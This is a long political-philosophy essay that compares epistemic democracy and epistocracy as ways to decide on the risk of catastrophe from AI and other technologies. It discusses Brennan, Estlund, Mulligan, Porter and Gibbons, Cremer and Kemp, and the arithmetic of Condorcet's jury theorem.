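# Epistemic democracy and epistocracy on judging the risk of technological catastrophe

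## What epistemic democrats and epistocrats disagree about

Epistemic democracy is the view that democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach correct or good decisions. Epistocracy is any system that by law gives more political power to people with more knowledge or competence. Philosophers and political scientists have mostly debated the two with ordinary politics in mind, such as taxes, welfare and the choice of a president. A catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity, is a different kind of subject. Some people who study artificial intelligence think a failure of very capable AI systems could cause one, while others think the danger is remote. Governments have to decide what to do before anybody knows who is right.

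Epistemic democrats and epistocrats both judge a political system at least partly by its results, and many democrats think that is the wrong place to start. Pure proceduralists hold that democracy is right because it is fair, whatever it decides. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for instance, holds that democracy has value in itself because it treats people as equals. In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon sorts these positions by two claims. The normative claim is that democratic procedures need some tendency to get things right to be legitimate, and the descriptive claim is that they have this tendency. Epistemic democrats accept both. People who accept the normative claim but think that democracies in fact decide badly have a reason to look for a more reliable system, and epistocracy is the obvious candidate. Proceduralists reject the normative claim, so they can accept the evidence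 of voter ignorance and still support equal votes.

The dispute goes back to Plato, who wanted philosopher-kings, and Aristotle, who replied that the many may collectively judge better than the few best. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority in a large group is almost certainly right if its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly all adults to vote but proposed extra votes for bankers, manufacturers, members of the professions, university graduates and anyone who passed a voluntary examination, as long as these voters could never outweigh everyone else combined. Estlund coined the word "epistocracy", from the Greek for knowledge, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) to name a position he was arguing against. Hélène Landemore, a political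 theorist at Yale, has since defended the many on the ground that large groups think in more varied ways than small expert ones. A reviewer in Democracy Journal describes her latest book, *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), as a case for replacing elected officials with randomly selected citizens. The philosopher Jason Brennan took the opposite side in *Against Democracy* (2016), which its publisher, Princeton University Press, bills as the first sustained defence of rule by the knowledgeable.

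The words "by law" in the definition of epistocracy matter. A minister who listens to scientists does not run an epistocracy, and neither does a country where educated people happen to have more influence. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan calls a regime epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes power according to competence and the good faith to use it. That leaves room for much milder arrangements than Plato's. Brennan lists five:

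- only citizens who qualify as competent may vote or stand for office;
- everyone votes, but more competent citizens have additional votes, as in Mill's scheme;
- a lottery picks some thousands of citizens, who earn the vote by completing exercises such as deliberating together;
- a democratic body makes the laws, and a body of restricted membership can veto them;
- everyone votes and takes a quiz on basic political knowledge, and the score sets the weight of the vote.

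Expert agencies are hard to classify as democratic or epistocratic. An independent central bank, or a regulator staffed by engineers that can close a reactor, has legal authority because of what its staff know. Where an elected legislature can overrule or abolish the agency, it seems more natural to call this delegation within a democracy. But the distinction is not sharp, and much practical policy on dangerous technology is a borderline case.

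Brennan also holds that the choice between the two systems depends on which would perform better in the real world. An epistemic democrat who cares only about results could agree, so their disagreement is largely about facts. Not every epistemic democrat cares only about results. Estlund's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry summarises it, requires a procedure to do better than a coin toss and to have a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Estlund argues that fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is also fair.

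Decisions can be judged on performance only if there is something for them to be correct about. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, traces the standard formulation to a 1986 essay by Joshua Cohen. On Cohen's account, there is a standard of correctness independent of the vote's outcome, votes express beliefs about what meets that standard rather than wishes, and people adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. Schwartzberg notes the most obvious objection, that few of the questions facing a democracy may have right answers. The objection has less force against at least one part of a decision about catastrophe, whether the disaster will happen, because that question has a factual answer of a kind that other parts of the decision lack.

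### Three questions inside one decision

In an example Hannon discusses, the philosopher Fabienne Peter imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge. She stipulates that the decision depends only on whether the planned bridge would be stable, which the town engineer is competent to judge. In such a case a vote is pointless and possibly dangerous. Real towns also argue over how strong is strong enough, who pays, and whether a ferry would do, and an engineer isn't trained to settle those questions.

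Elizabeth Anderson's example of a pollution law, as Schwartzberg describes it, is more realistic. The law succeeds if it reduces pollution to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. Measurement can show whether pollution has fallen, but the public has to decide whether pollution is a common concern, how much it matters, and whether the results are good enough.

A decision about a dangerous technology contains three questions, which people often answer in one breath:

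- **Likelihood:** how probable is the disaster?
- **Acceptable risk:** how much risk is worth taking, and for what benefit?
- **Policy:** which law or institution should the society adopt?

Suppose a parliament is considering a rule that no company may train an AI model more capable than the existing ones without a licence. The people who build and test these models know things that help in judging how likely a catastrophe is, such as how earlier models behaved in safety tests and how quickly their abilities have grown. But even on this question their knowledge is limited, because whether a failure turns into a catastrophe also depends on what armies, firms and governments do, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in that.

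How much risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Better models might bring new medicines, and a patient who needs one soon may weigh the same danger differently from a healthy young parent without either being mistaken. Estlund remarks that it is easier to grant that there are experts on technical matters than on moral ones, and acceptable risk is largely a moral matter. Judging it also takes knowledge, since someone who can't tell one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand will have trouble saying which they would accept. Condorcet thought even acceptable risk could be calculated, though few people today would let a mathematician alone set the figure. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, opens with the figure Condorcet worked out for the acceptable risk of a false conviction in a just society, 0.999993, which leaves about one chance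 in 145,000 of condemning an innocent person.

Policy questions require yet another kind of knowledge. Judging a licensing scheme, for example, means asking whether companies would move their training to a country without licences, whether an inspector can tell how capable a model will be before its training is finished, and whether the licensing office would end up serving the largest firms. A retired drug regulator may have better answers to these questions than the person who designed the model.

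A hypothetical example shows that these are separate questions. Suppose two people agree that licensing would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.7 percent and delay new medicines by five years. They could still vote on opposite sides because they disagree about what the reduction is worth. A third person might put the danger at 10 percent and still vote against licensing, expecting it to drive training abroad, where nobody would supervise it. A yes-or-no vote would not show these reasons. An epistocrat who wants to select competent voters therefore has to specify the kind of competence required, since a quiz on machine learning and a quiz on regulation would pick out different people. Epistemic democrats face a similar problem, because a public that knows how much risk it will accept may still be badly wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

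### Why catastrophe is a hard test

Arguments for the wisdom of large groups usually rely on individual mistakes cancelling out, but correlated errors, which voters tend to make together, don't cancel. A secret ballot doesn't prevent them, because voters can make the same mistakes even when none influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry attributes this to common causes, namely shared evidence, concepts, methods and circumstances. Evidence that misleads one voter probably misleads others who share it. Schwartzberg makes a similar point about voters who follow the same opinion leaders instead of using their own judgment. Most citizens will have learned what they know about AI risk from a handful of news stories and prominent people. Experts can also make correlated errors, since many of them trained in the same departments, read the same papers and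 work for the same few companies.

Because catastrophes are rare, a high overall rate of correct answers is also weak evidence of good judgment. Someone who answers "no disaster" to every warning will be right nearly all the time but will miss the catastrophe when it comes. A person can be good at avoiding missed catastrophes (failing to take precautions against a real danger) and bad at avoiding false alarms (taking precautions against a danger that is not real), or the reverse. The same encyclopedia entry describes a form of the jury theorem that treats the two errors separately. It requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent, so a judge who always acquits fails the requirement however few defendants are guilty.

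Democracies do some things well because they get repeated and visible feedback. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The usual explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that politicians who face elections and newspapers have reason to respond to the needs of the poor. Famines had also happened before, so people could recognize one, and a government that let one begin could still act before it got worse. An AI catastrophe has no precedent to learn from and may leave no chance to apply its lessons, so experts lack feedback as much as voters do.

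Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, argues that the problem is not only missing data. To check that a voting procedure is reliable, one has to know which decisions were correct, and people dispute that. A chemist would face the same difficulty if checking a thermometer required knowing the water's temperature, and knowing the temperature required an accurate thermometer. Williams is writing about justice, where the dispute may never end. A dispute about the likelihood of a catastrophe could be settled by a fact, but that fact may become known too late to help anyone. Hannon suggests that epistemic democrats could use calibration, which means seeing how democracies do on less controversial matters and extrapolating to the contested ones. For a danger without precedent that is a long extrapolation, and an epistocrat who vouches for experts based on their ordinary work has to make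 one just as long.

### What a probability means when nothing has happened yet

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by working out what share of similar houses burned over many years. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so someone who puts the chance of one this century at 5 percent is expressing a degree of belief. They are about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty.

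Such a number can still be better or worse. It has to fit the speaker's other beliefs, so nobody can sensibly put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 below the chance by 2050. The speaker should be able to say which steps would lead to the disaster and how likely each one is. The speaker may also have a record of forecasts on other subjects, and about one in twenty of the things a good forecaster calls 5 percent likely should happen. But nobody can check the 5 percent against the event itself, because a single outcome, whether catastrophe or not, would not show that the figure was wrong.

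This makes "correct decision" ambiguous. A government that pays for precautions against a 5 percent danger will most likely have paid to prevent something that was never going to happen. The decision was a false alarm if judged by what happened, but it may have been sensible given what people could have known, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that never burns. Voting models usually score decisions by the facts, while people arguing about real policy tend to switch between the two standards.

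### The evidence available

Nobody can run the decisive test, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on only part of the problem. Philosophers can work out what would follow if some people knew better, but they can't establish by argument alone that some people do. Mathematical models give exact conditions under which large groups are reliable, though it remains open whether real voters meet them. Surveys of political knowledge measure what citizens know about government, which is different from how well they can judge an unfamiliar technology. In experiments, researchers can isolate a single cause of error, such as loyalty to a group or copying other people's answers, but they can score accuracy only on tasks whose answers they already know.

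Forecasting tournaments and betting markets come closer to measuring how well people judge the future. But they work best on events that resolve within a few years, and nobody who bet on the end of civilisation could collect their winnings. Opinion polls record what people want, so they are better evidence of how much risk is acceptable than of how likely a catastrophe is. Past votes by citizens on hazardous technologies involve real stakes and real institutions, but there are few of them, and people still dispute which were right.

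The comparison is also uneven. Democracies have long records that include their failures, while Brennan concedes that the most promising forms of epistocracy are untried and that the evidence does not yet definitely favour them. It would be easy to judge real voters against imaginary experts, or to dismiss any reform because it is untested. Williams suggests a fairer burden of proof, under which epistemic democrats need only show that, on the evidence, democracy is more reliable than epistocracy. By that standard, proof that voters judge catastrophic risk badly would not settle the matter until someone had tested their proposed replacements on the same questions.

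## Philosophical arguments over rule by the knowledgeable

Because no epistocracy has a track record to draw on, *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) begins its case for one with three imaginary juries that each convict a defendant. The first jury paid no attention to the trial. The second followed some of it but decided on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third, made up of Christians, convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Most people would agree that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and that a government that knew how the jury had reached them would be wrong to enforce them.

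The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, on the strength of a decision that an incompetent or morally unreasonable body made, or that any body made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
2. Elections lead to decisions of this kind, because governments impose the results by force, the stakes are high and citizens can't opt out.
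3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics, and electorates often decide accordingly.
4. Universal suffrage, as countries now practise it, is therefore unjust.
5. Limiting the vote to competent citizens would be a smaller injustice and would probably lead to better policy.

The competence principle concerns how people reach a decision, whatever they decide. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because a witchdoctor tossed alphabet soup into burning fat and read off its name. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug happens to be the right one. The principle also applies to each decision separately, so a jury can't excuse one careless verdict by pointing to its good work in other trials. This makes the principle very demanding when the danger is new. A panel of engineers may have an excellent record on bridges and still be unable to judge competently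 whether a more capable AI model could cause a catastrophe. If nobody can, then whoever decides violates the principle, experts included, and it gives no reason to move votes from one group to another.

The principle's wording also treats action and inaction differently. A government imposes a ban on training large AI models by force, while leaving the companies alone forces nobody to do anything. An ignorant electorate might therefore violate the principle by voting for a ban, yet comply with it by voting against badly needed precautions. Brennan can answer this objection, because he defends the principle partly on the ground that nobody may expose others to undue risk, and careless inaction can do that too. But this is a broader principle than the one about juries, and it would apply to companies and regulators as much as to voters.

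The step from electorates to individual voters is also disputable. An electorate might decide well even if many of its members know little, and some mathematical models imply that it would. Brennan thinks these models don't describe real democracies and doesn't pursue them, so this part of his argument depends on the evidence of voters' errors. He adds that a conviction loses its authority if some jurors turn out to be racist, even if the others were reasonable. But a trial jury is small enough for a few racists to swing the verdict. With millions of voters, the objection has to be that the incompetent ones change the result, which is again a factual claim.

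The jury analogy also supports a remedy other than an exam. As Brennan notes, American courts pick potential jurors at random from the adults in a district and dismiss some who show bias or certain kinds of incompetence. Jurors become competent to judge the case mainly by hearing the evidence and arguing about it, without having to pass a test in criminology. A defender of mini-publics, small groups of citizens chosen by lottery who hear evidence before deciding, could accept the competence principle and conclude that voters need a process like a trial to become competent.

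### How the schemes would work

Brennan develops restricted suffrage further than any other scheme in this paper. Would-be voters would take something like a driving test, covering basic social science and facts about the candidates, and those who failed could study and try again. Brennan himself raises a good objection with the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister favours one of them. Sally would fail the test yet vote sensibly, and Brennan admits that an exam can't easily detect her kind of competence. On AI risk, nearly everyone is in Sally's position, including most experts, since a person who understands how models learn usually has to trust somebody else about arms control or power grids.

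Exams are also open to abuse. Brennan expects that a party in power might use them to disenfranchise its opponents. Mulligan notes in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* that this has already happened in the United States, where officials under Jim Crow gave impossibly hard literacy tests only to black citizens.

Mulligan describes a 1998 proposal by Harwood that is a modern version of Mill's plural voting. Citizens would get more votes the more education they had, up to a limit, and education at every level would be free. This avoids disenfranchising anyone, but a degree is a crude measure of relevant knowledge. In a referendum on reactors, a dentist and a reactor engineer with equally long educations would get the same number of extra votes.

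An epistocratic council with a veto could strike down laws but couldn't make any, which is a serious limitation when the subject is catastrophe. The council could block a panicky ban on AI research or the repeal of a licensing law, but if parliament never passed a licensing law, it would have nothing to veto. It would therefore protect a country from false alarms better than from missed catastrophes. It could even cause a missed catastrophe if its members wrongly thought the danger remote and struck down the precautions. Voters couldn't remove them for it, and giving voters that power would restore the influence that the council exists to check.

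Brennan's proposal for "government by simulated oracle" corrects votes statistically. Everybody votes, takes a quiz and supplies demographic information. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had been fully informed, and that estimate decides the election. Mulligan objects that nobody knows what belongs on the quiz, and that the opinions of groups whose education has suffered from past injustice would count for less. The method also has a problem with new dangers, because the estimate is based on the votes of well-informed people and can't contain more knowledge than they have. If people with full marks are only guessing about a technology that doesn't exist yet, the estimate attributes their guesses to everyone else.

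### Mulligan's weighted votes

Mulligan would do without exams and diplomas. He starts with a patient, Jones, who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save him. Four interns each have a 60 percent chance of naming the right one, and a specialist has a 75 percent chance. If Jones follows the majority of the five, he survives with probability 73.4 percent, so he would do better to ignore the interns and listen to the specialist. He can do better still by giving each doctor a weight of

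ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the doctor's competence, meaning the probability of picking the correct option, and then choosing the treatment with the larger total. Each intern gets a weight of about 0.41 and the specialist about 1.10. The specialist then prevails unless all four interns disagree, and Jones's chance of survival rises to 76.3 percent. As long as the doctors' errors are independent, no other rule does better. Mulligan's point against epistemic democrats is that many of them rely on models of this kind but assume that all voters are equally competent, which is exactly what epistocrats deny.

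The gain depends on having the right weights. Suppose the disease is new, so that the specialist's real chance of being right is only 55 percent, but Jones still gives her the weight appropriate to 75 percent. The weighted rule would then save him 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent if he gave each doctor one equal vote. Weighting votes on an unprecedented danger carries the same risk, because any evidence of the voters' competence comes from other subjects.

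Mulligan borrows a procedure called Q to estimate the competence of real citizens. Q starts with a provisional competence for each voter and uses the votes in past elections to infer which options were probably correct. It then uses those answers to re-estimate each voter's competence, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. In Mulligan's example, seven simulated voters of very different ability decide eleven questions. Equal votes give the right answer on six, while votes weighted by Q give the right answer on all eleven, even though Q uses no information about which answers are right.

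This is one small simulation, and three of its seven voters end up with negative weights, so their votes for an option reduce its chances. Mulligan says that such weights can be rescaled into Mill's system, in which everybody has at least one vote, but no rescaling turns a negative weight into a vote. The state would also have to record how each citizen voted, and Mulligan suggests keeping the competence scores classified so that nobody could boast of a high one.

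Q also treats agreement with other voters as a sign of competence. If Smith votes for one candidate and 120 million people vote for the other, Mulligan thinks we should think poorly of Smith's judgment. That is reasonable if the 120 million decided independently. But if they relied on the same reassuring opinion leaders, Smith may be the only person who noticed the danger, and a few such episodes would leave Smith with little influence when it was needed most. Mulligan admits he has no idea whether the scheme would produce better results than equal votes.

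### Estlund's reply

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that political decisions can be better or worse and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. A nutritionist may know what you ought to eat and still have no right to make you eat it. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

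Something other than expertise therefore has to justify political power. Estlund proposes that the justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't say exactly which views qualify, but he excludes the belief that one's own race should rule the others, and the views of people who are crazy or vicious. A view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if one religion were true and its followers therefore knew best about some political questions, they couldn't rule everyone else on that ground, because other people could reasonably doubt that the followers know anything special. Experts on AI risk would face similar doubts. Some reasonable citizens may trust the engineers who build the models, but others may distrust them because their salaries depend on building more.

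Some philosophers reject the acceptability requirement, but even without it, there are problems with inferring that people who know more should have power. According to *Authority and Expertise*, the only plausible argument for giving experts authority is that obeying them makes up for one's own unreliability. That argument works only if the decision to obey isn't subject to much the same unreliability. Someone who can't tell whether an AI model is dangerous may be just as bad at telling which expert to obey.

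Even if everyone could agree on a test of competence, the people who pass it might share a hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. This is Estlund's demographic objection, which he first raised against Mill's proposal to give the educated extra votes. The objection applies if a reasonable person could suspect such a bias and nobody could show the suspicion to be groundless, even if no such bias exists. Landa and Pevnick (2019) report that many theorists think this objection, together with disagreement about who counts as competent, puts epistocracy in very serious doubt. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalise it into a problem of selection bias, which they say will often affect procedures that choose voters by their observed competence.

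If political power depended on passing an exam on machine learning, many of the people who passed would work for AI companies. They might play down the danger because they earn their living from the technology, or exaggerate it because they spend all day thinking about how powerful it is. It's hard to know which bias is stronger, so it would be hard to correct for the net effect.

One of Brennan's replies is that the expert/boss fallacy doesn't apply to his argument, because he never claims that experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people shouldn't be. This reply is fair but incomplete. Once the incompetent have lost the vote, the remaining voters rule over them, and the people excluded can still ask what gives those voters the right to rule. Brennan concedes that the competence principle doesn't answer this question, since it specifies only who should not have power.

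Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would fail Estlund's requirement, but replies that voting ages fail it too. Some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than many adults, and a reasonable person could suspect adults of a shared bias, such as being willing to leave large public debts to their children. Most people regard the voting age as a small injustice at worst. He concludes that a well-run exam would be about as bad, whereas universal suffrage is like enforcing verdicts from juries known to be incompetent. The comparison with age is weaker than it looks, because almost everyone turns eighteen but some people would never pass the exam. Brennan thinks nearly everyone could pass with enough effort, but that effort would be far harder for a single parent with two jobs than for a student.

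He answers the complaint that disadvantaged minorities would fail more often by saying that the same may be true of medical degrees, yet nobody concludes that surgeons shouldn't need them. He thinks the injustice lies in the earlier disadvantage. This addresses the complaint about fairness but not the demographic objection, which is about whether the people who pass would decide well. A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients die, but there is no comparable check on a voter's judgment about catastrophic risk.

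Finally, Brennan suggests that democracy may also fail the acceptability requirement, since a reasonable person could object to being ruled by incompetent voters. If so, few forms of government could meet it. Estlund has to show that democracy can, and he too turns to juries. A properly conducted trial gives the jailer a duty to hold the convict and gives everyone else a duty not to take revenge on someone the jury has acquitted, even when the verdict is mistaken. It creates these duties partly because it tends to reach the right verdict. He argues that democracy works in the same way. It has to do better than chance, and it has to be the most reliable of the arrangements that all qualified points of view can accept. A more accurate epistocracy might therefore exist and still be ruled out because some qualified points of view could not accept it.

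On catastrophic risk, the two philosophers differ mainly in that Estlund judges a procedure by its general tendency, while Brennan judges each decision. A democracy could do better than chance over thousands of laws on schools and taxes and still make the wrong choice about a technology that leads to catastrophe. By Estlund's standard it would normally have had the right to make that choice, though he sets some limit to how unjust a law can be before people may disobey it. His standard may be a good way to determine who is entitled to decide, but it is little help in judging who is more likely to prevent the disaster, and Estlund openly allows that this might be somebody else.

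### Does a record of preventing famine carry over?

Estlund proposes a form of calibration to check that democracies beat chance. Hannon explains that the test cases are "primary bads" that all reasonable people think it important to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Critics reply that the list is disputable, since some wars are justified. Still, democracies have a fairly good record. They generally don't fight one another or murder their own citizens on a large scale, and they tend to be more prosperous than other states.

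Democracy's record on disasters such as famine is evidence about a new kind of disaster only if the causes of that record still apply. The visible victims and known remedies that help against famine will be missing, but other causes might remain. A free press can publish an engineer's warning before anyone dies, and Estlund values protection for dissenters partly because it helps a society discover its errors. These freedoms give democracy an advantage over a dictatorship that jails the engineer, but not over an epistocracy with a free press, which is the comparison Brennan asks for.

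Epidemics are probably the closest case on Estlund's list to a technological catastrophe, because severe ones are rare and early precautions can look excessive. The record on epidemics is worse. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that contemporary democracies responded ineffectively to COVID-19, and that most democracies and most existing non-democracies would have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier virus.

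Voters have had little to do with democracies' avoidance of nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the United States gave the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons and surrounded those weapons with unprecedented secrecy. The absence of a nuclear war so far is therefore better evidence about how presidents and generals have acted, and about luck, than about how well electorates judge risk.

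Hannon also considers evidence from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that only about 15 percent of people solve alone but up to 80 percent solve after discussing it in a group. People can check the puzzle's solution once somebody has explained it. No such check exists for an argument about whether future AI systems will escape human control, so discussion might just spread the more persuasive view.

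### Two papers on extinction

Porter and Gibbons discuss extinction directly, as do Cremer and Kemp, but the two pairs argue in opposite directions. Porter and Gibbons work from the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, meaning equal rights to vote and hold office. They also don't know which generation they belong to, so they choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

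Porter and Gibbons argue that the people choosing principles of justice in Rawls's thought experiment would care greatly about existential risk, which they define to include both extinction and a permanent worldwide tyranny. Rawls himself put basic needs ahead of the liberties, and people must survive to exercise political liberties. The choosers would also know that democratic voters tend to be ignorant and irrational, and that elected politicians tend to favour the short term. They would therefore doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, but would have no way to learn which system does. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the choosers have reason to stop requiring equal political liberty and to allow experiments with other systems, provided these keep the rest of Rawls's liberties.

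Porter and Gibbons don't claim that democracy handles existential risk worse than the alternatives, or that their reason outweighs every reason in favour of equal votes. But this caution leaves them with a very weak premise. It is doubtful whether *any* system always minimises existential risk, and the same reasoning would give the choosers some reason to drop other liberties. Freedom of the press, for example, may not always minimise risk if newspapers can print instructions for making a dangerous virus. Porter and Gibbons accept that their argument might extend to other requirements of justice, which many readers will see as a reason to distrust it.

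Porter and Gibbons defend experiments by comparing people choosing a political system to a man betting on horse races who sees one horse limp past with three legs in casts. He knows little about the other horses, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win. A bettor can find out who won, but Porter and Gibbons concede that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to learn which system copes best. Their experiments would therefore have to measure something else, such as whether decisions are informed and far-sighted. An experiment with the franchise is also harder to call off than a bet, because the people it harms may be the ones who can no longer vote to end it. Brennan's idea of trying voter exams first in a single state, such as New Hampshire, limits the damage. Such a trial could show whether officials run the exam honestly, but it is unlikely to show whether the voters who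 pass are better judges of extinction risk.

Only part of the case against democracy concerns knowledge. Porter and Gibbons suggest that short-termism may be the most important of the three defects. Well-informed voters wouldn't fix it if politicians still had to win the next election and please the same donors. Longer terms or a chamber chosen by lot might help, and neither requires anyone to pass a test. Porter and Gibbons suspect that randomly selected bodies would counteract voters' ignorance better than the other reforms they consider, because the members could hear experts and deliberate. But they object that such bodies would have mainly advisory powers, and that one that screened out especially ignorant citizens might do better still. They offer no evidence that screening would improve these bodies, though it is possible.

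Cremer and Kemp describe the study of existential risk as a small field, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a lot of money from billionaires and growing influence on governments. They argue that its leading approach rests on unusual moral views, including the view that failing to reach an advanced technological future would itself be an existential catastrophe. They also complain that prominent work in the field recommends research on making advanced AI safe but seldom considers delaying or stopping it. Their criticism is close to Estlund's demographic objection, applied to a real group of experts. The field's make-up gives a reasonable outsider grounds for suspicion, though it doesn't prove that the field's estimates are wrong.

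Some advocates of public involvement give three reasons for it. The future of humanity belongs to everyone, so everyone should have a say in which risks are worth taking. Large and diverse groups make better judgments than small expert ones. And democracies guard against extreme measures, because ordinary citizens would refuse the ones that a few theorists might talk themselves into.

The first reason is strong, but it concerns how much risk is acceptable. It doesn't show that the public can tell how likely a catastrophe is. Cremer and Kemp rely on the second reason to show that. They take it mainly from Landemore and from a mathematical model by Hong and Page, but Mulligan cites a critic who considers the model's central theorem unsound. Cremer and Kemp's claim that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right path is therefore much less secure than their claim that the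 public has a right to be heard.

History gives the fail-safe some support, since governments have often used emergencies to seize power. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. But some of their other examples count against them, because frightened democracies sometimes vote for extreme measures. The Patriot Act, which an elected Congress passed, became law in the United States 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

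The fail-safe is even weaker as protection against the catastrophe itself. Cremer and Kemp expect that voters won't tolerate a global catastrophic risk if they know that it could affect them, but Brennan disputes that voters would know. Cremer and Kemp also note that many people think citizens are far too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A public that is wary of every new technology would miss few catastrophes but raise many false alarms, which isn't obviously good judgment.

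The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal suffrage, so they class a legislature chosen by lot as a non-democratic system worth trying. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine policies on extinction and a wider public to approve the results, and they call this democracy. Both could support an experiment in which a randomly chosen assembly heard the evidence on AI and made recommendations. They would disagree about whether to screen its members for competence. Neither paper has evidence about how screened and unscreened assemblies would judge a danger nobody has seen.

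## Jury theorems and voters who share their errors

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the most exact support for the belief that large groups judge better than small ones. It concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The voters are independent, and each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of choosing the correct answer. Independence means that knowing one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is always more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

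Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that all three are right is 8/27 and the chance that exactly two are right is 12/27, so the majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74 percent. This calculation multiplies the voters' individual probabilities, which is valid only if the voters are independent.

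Larger groups do much better. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. A majority of eleven independent experts who are each right 75 percent of the time is right about 97 percent of the time. An epistemic democrat can therefore grant that experts are far more competent than ordinary voters and still prefer the voters, as long as there are enough of them.

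The proof that the probability approaches certainty uses the law of large numbers. Think of each vote as a toss of a coin that lands on the right answer 55 percent of the time. In a long series of tosses, the share of right answers settles close to 55 percent. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of voters. That is about 5 percentage points for 101 voters, 1.6 points for 1,001 and 0.05 points for a million. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 50 percent, which is five points too low. With 101 voters ordinary bad luck can do that, but with a million it practically never happens.

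By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand votes. Owen, Grofman and Feld extended the result to independent voters of unequal ability. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if average competence is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. But when voters are unequal, enlarging the group can make the majority less reliable, because the newcomers may be less competent than the existing members.

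Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 independent voters, each with a 51 percent chance of being right, would reach the right answer by majority vote with probability 0.99999999987. No real electorate is anywhere near that reliable, so at least one of the theorem's premises must be false, and they think it is the premise that voters are independent.

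### Why a secret ballot is not enough

Dietrich and Spiekermann use an example to show how common causes defeat independence even when nobody influences anybody else. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. It keeps the advisers from talking to one another and adopts the majority view. But the advisers have all seen the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they all rely on the same assumptions about how financial markets behave, so most of them wrongly predict growth. The weather could also make them err together if it gave them all a headache.

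A vote on licensing powerful AI models could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's strongest model passes its safety tests because the tests missed the dangerous behaviour. Newspapers report the result, and millions of people who have never discussed it with one another reasonably conclude that the danger is small.

A standard repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Given that test report and those newspaper stories, the remaining differences between readers' judgments are personal, and it is plausible to treat their votes as independent. But the competence premise then has to hold for every state of the evidence, including the misleading ones. People may well be right more often than not across all the questions they face, but they are usually wrong when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that independence is plausible only if the description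 of the situation includes many facts, while competence is plausible only if it includes few. The two premises are consistent, but hardly any realistic description of a decision makes both of them true.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example of how much damage this can do. Half of the questions are easy, and each voter gets those right 99 percent of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets those right 49 percent of the time. A voter picked at random is therefore right 74 percent of the time on average. But the majority in a very large electorate is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time.

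### An electorate as reliable as its evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence premise with a weaker one, which the encyclopedia calls a tendency to competence. A voter's competence now varies with the question and the evidence, and high values have to be at least as common as the matching low ones. A competence of 60 percent, for example, must occur at least as often as one of 40 percent, and 90 percent at least as often as 10 percent. If the votes are also independent once the common causes are fixed, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones. But their reliability no longer approaches certainty. It approaches

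(probability that the question is easy) + ½ × (probability that it is borderline),

where a question is easy if voters are more likely than not to get it right, given the evidence they share, and borderline if their chance is exactly one half.

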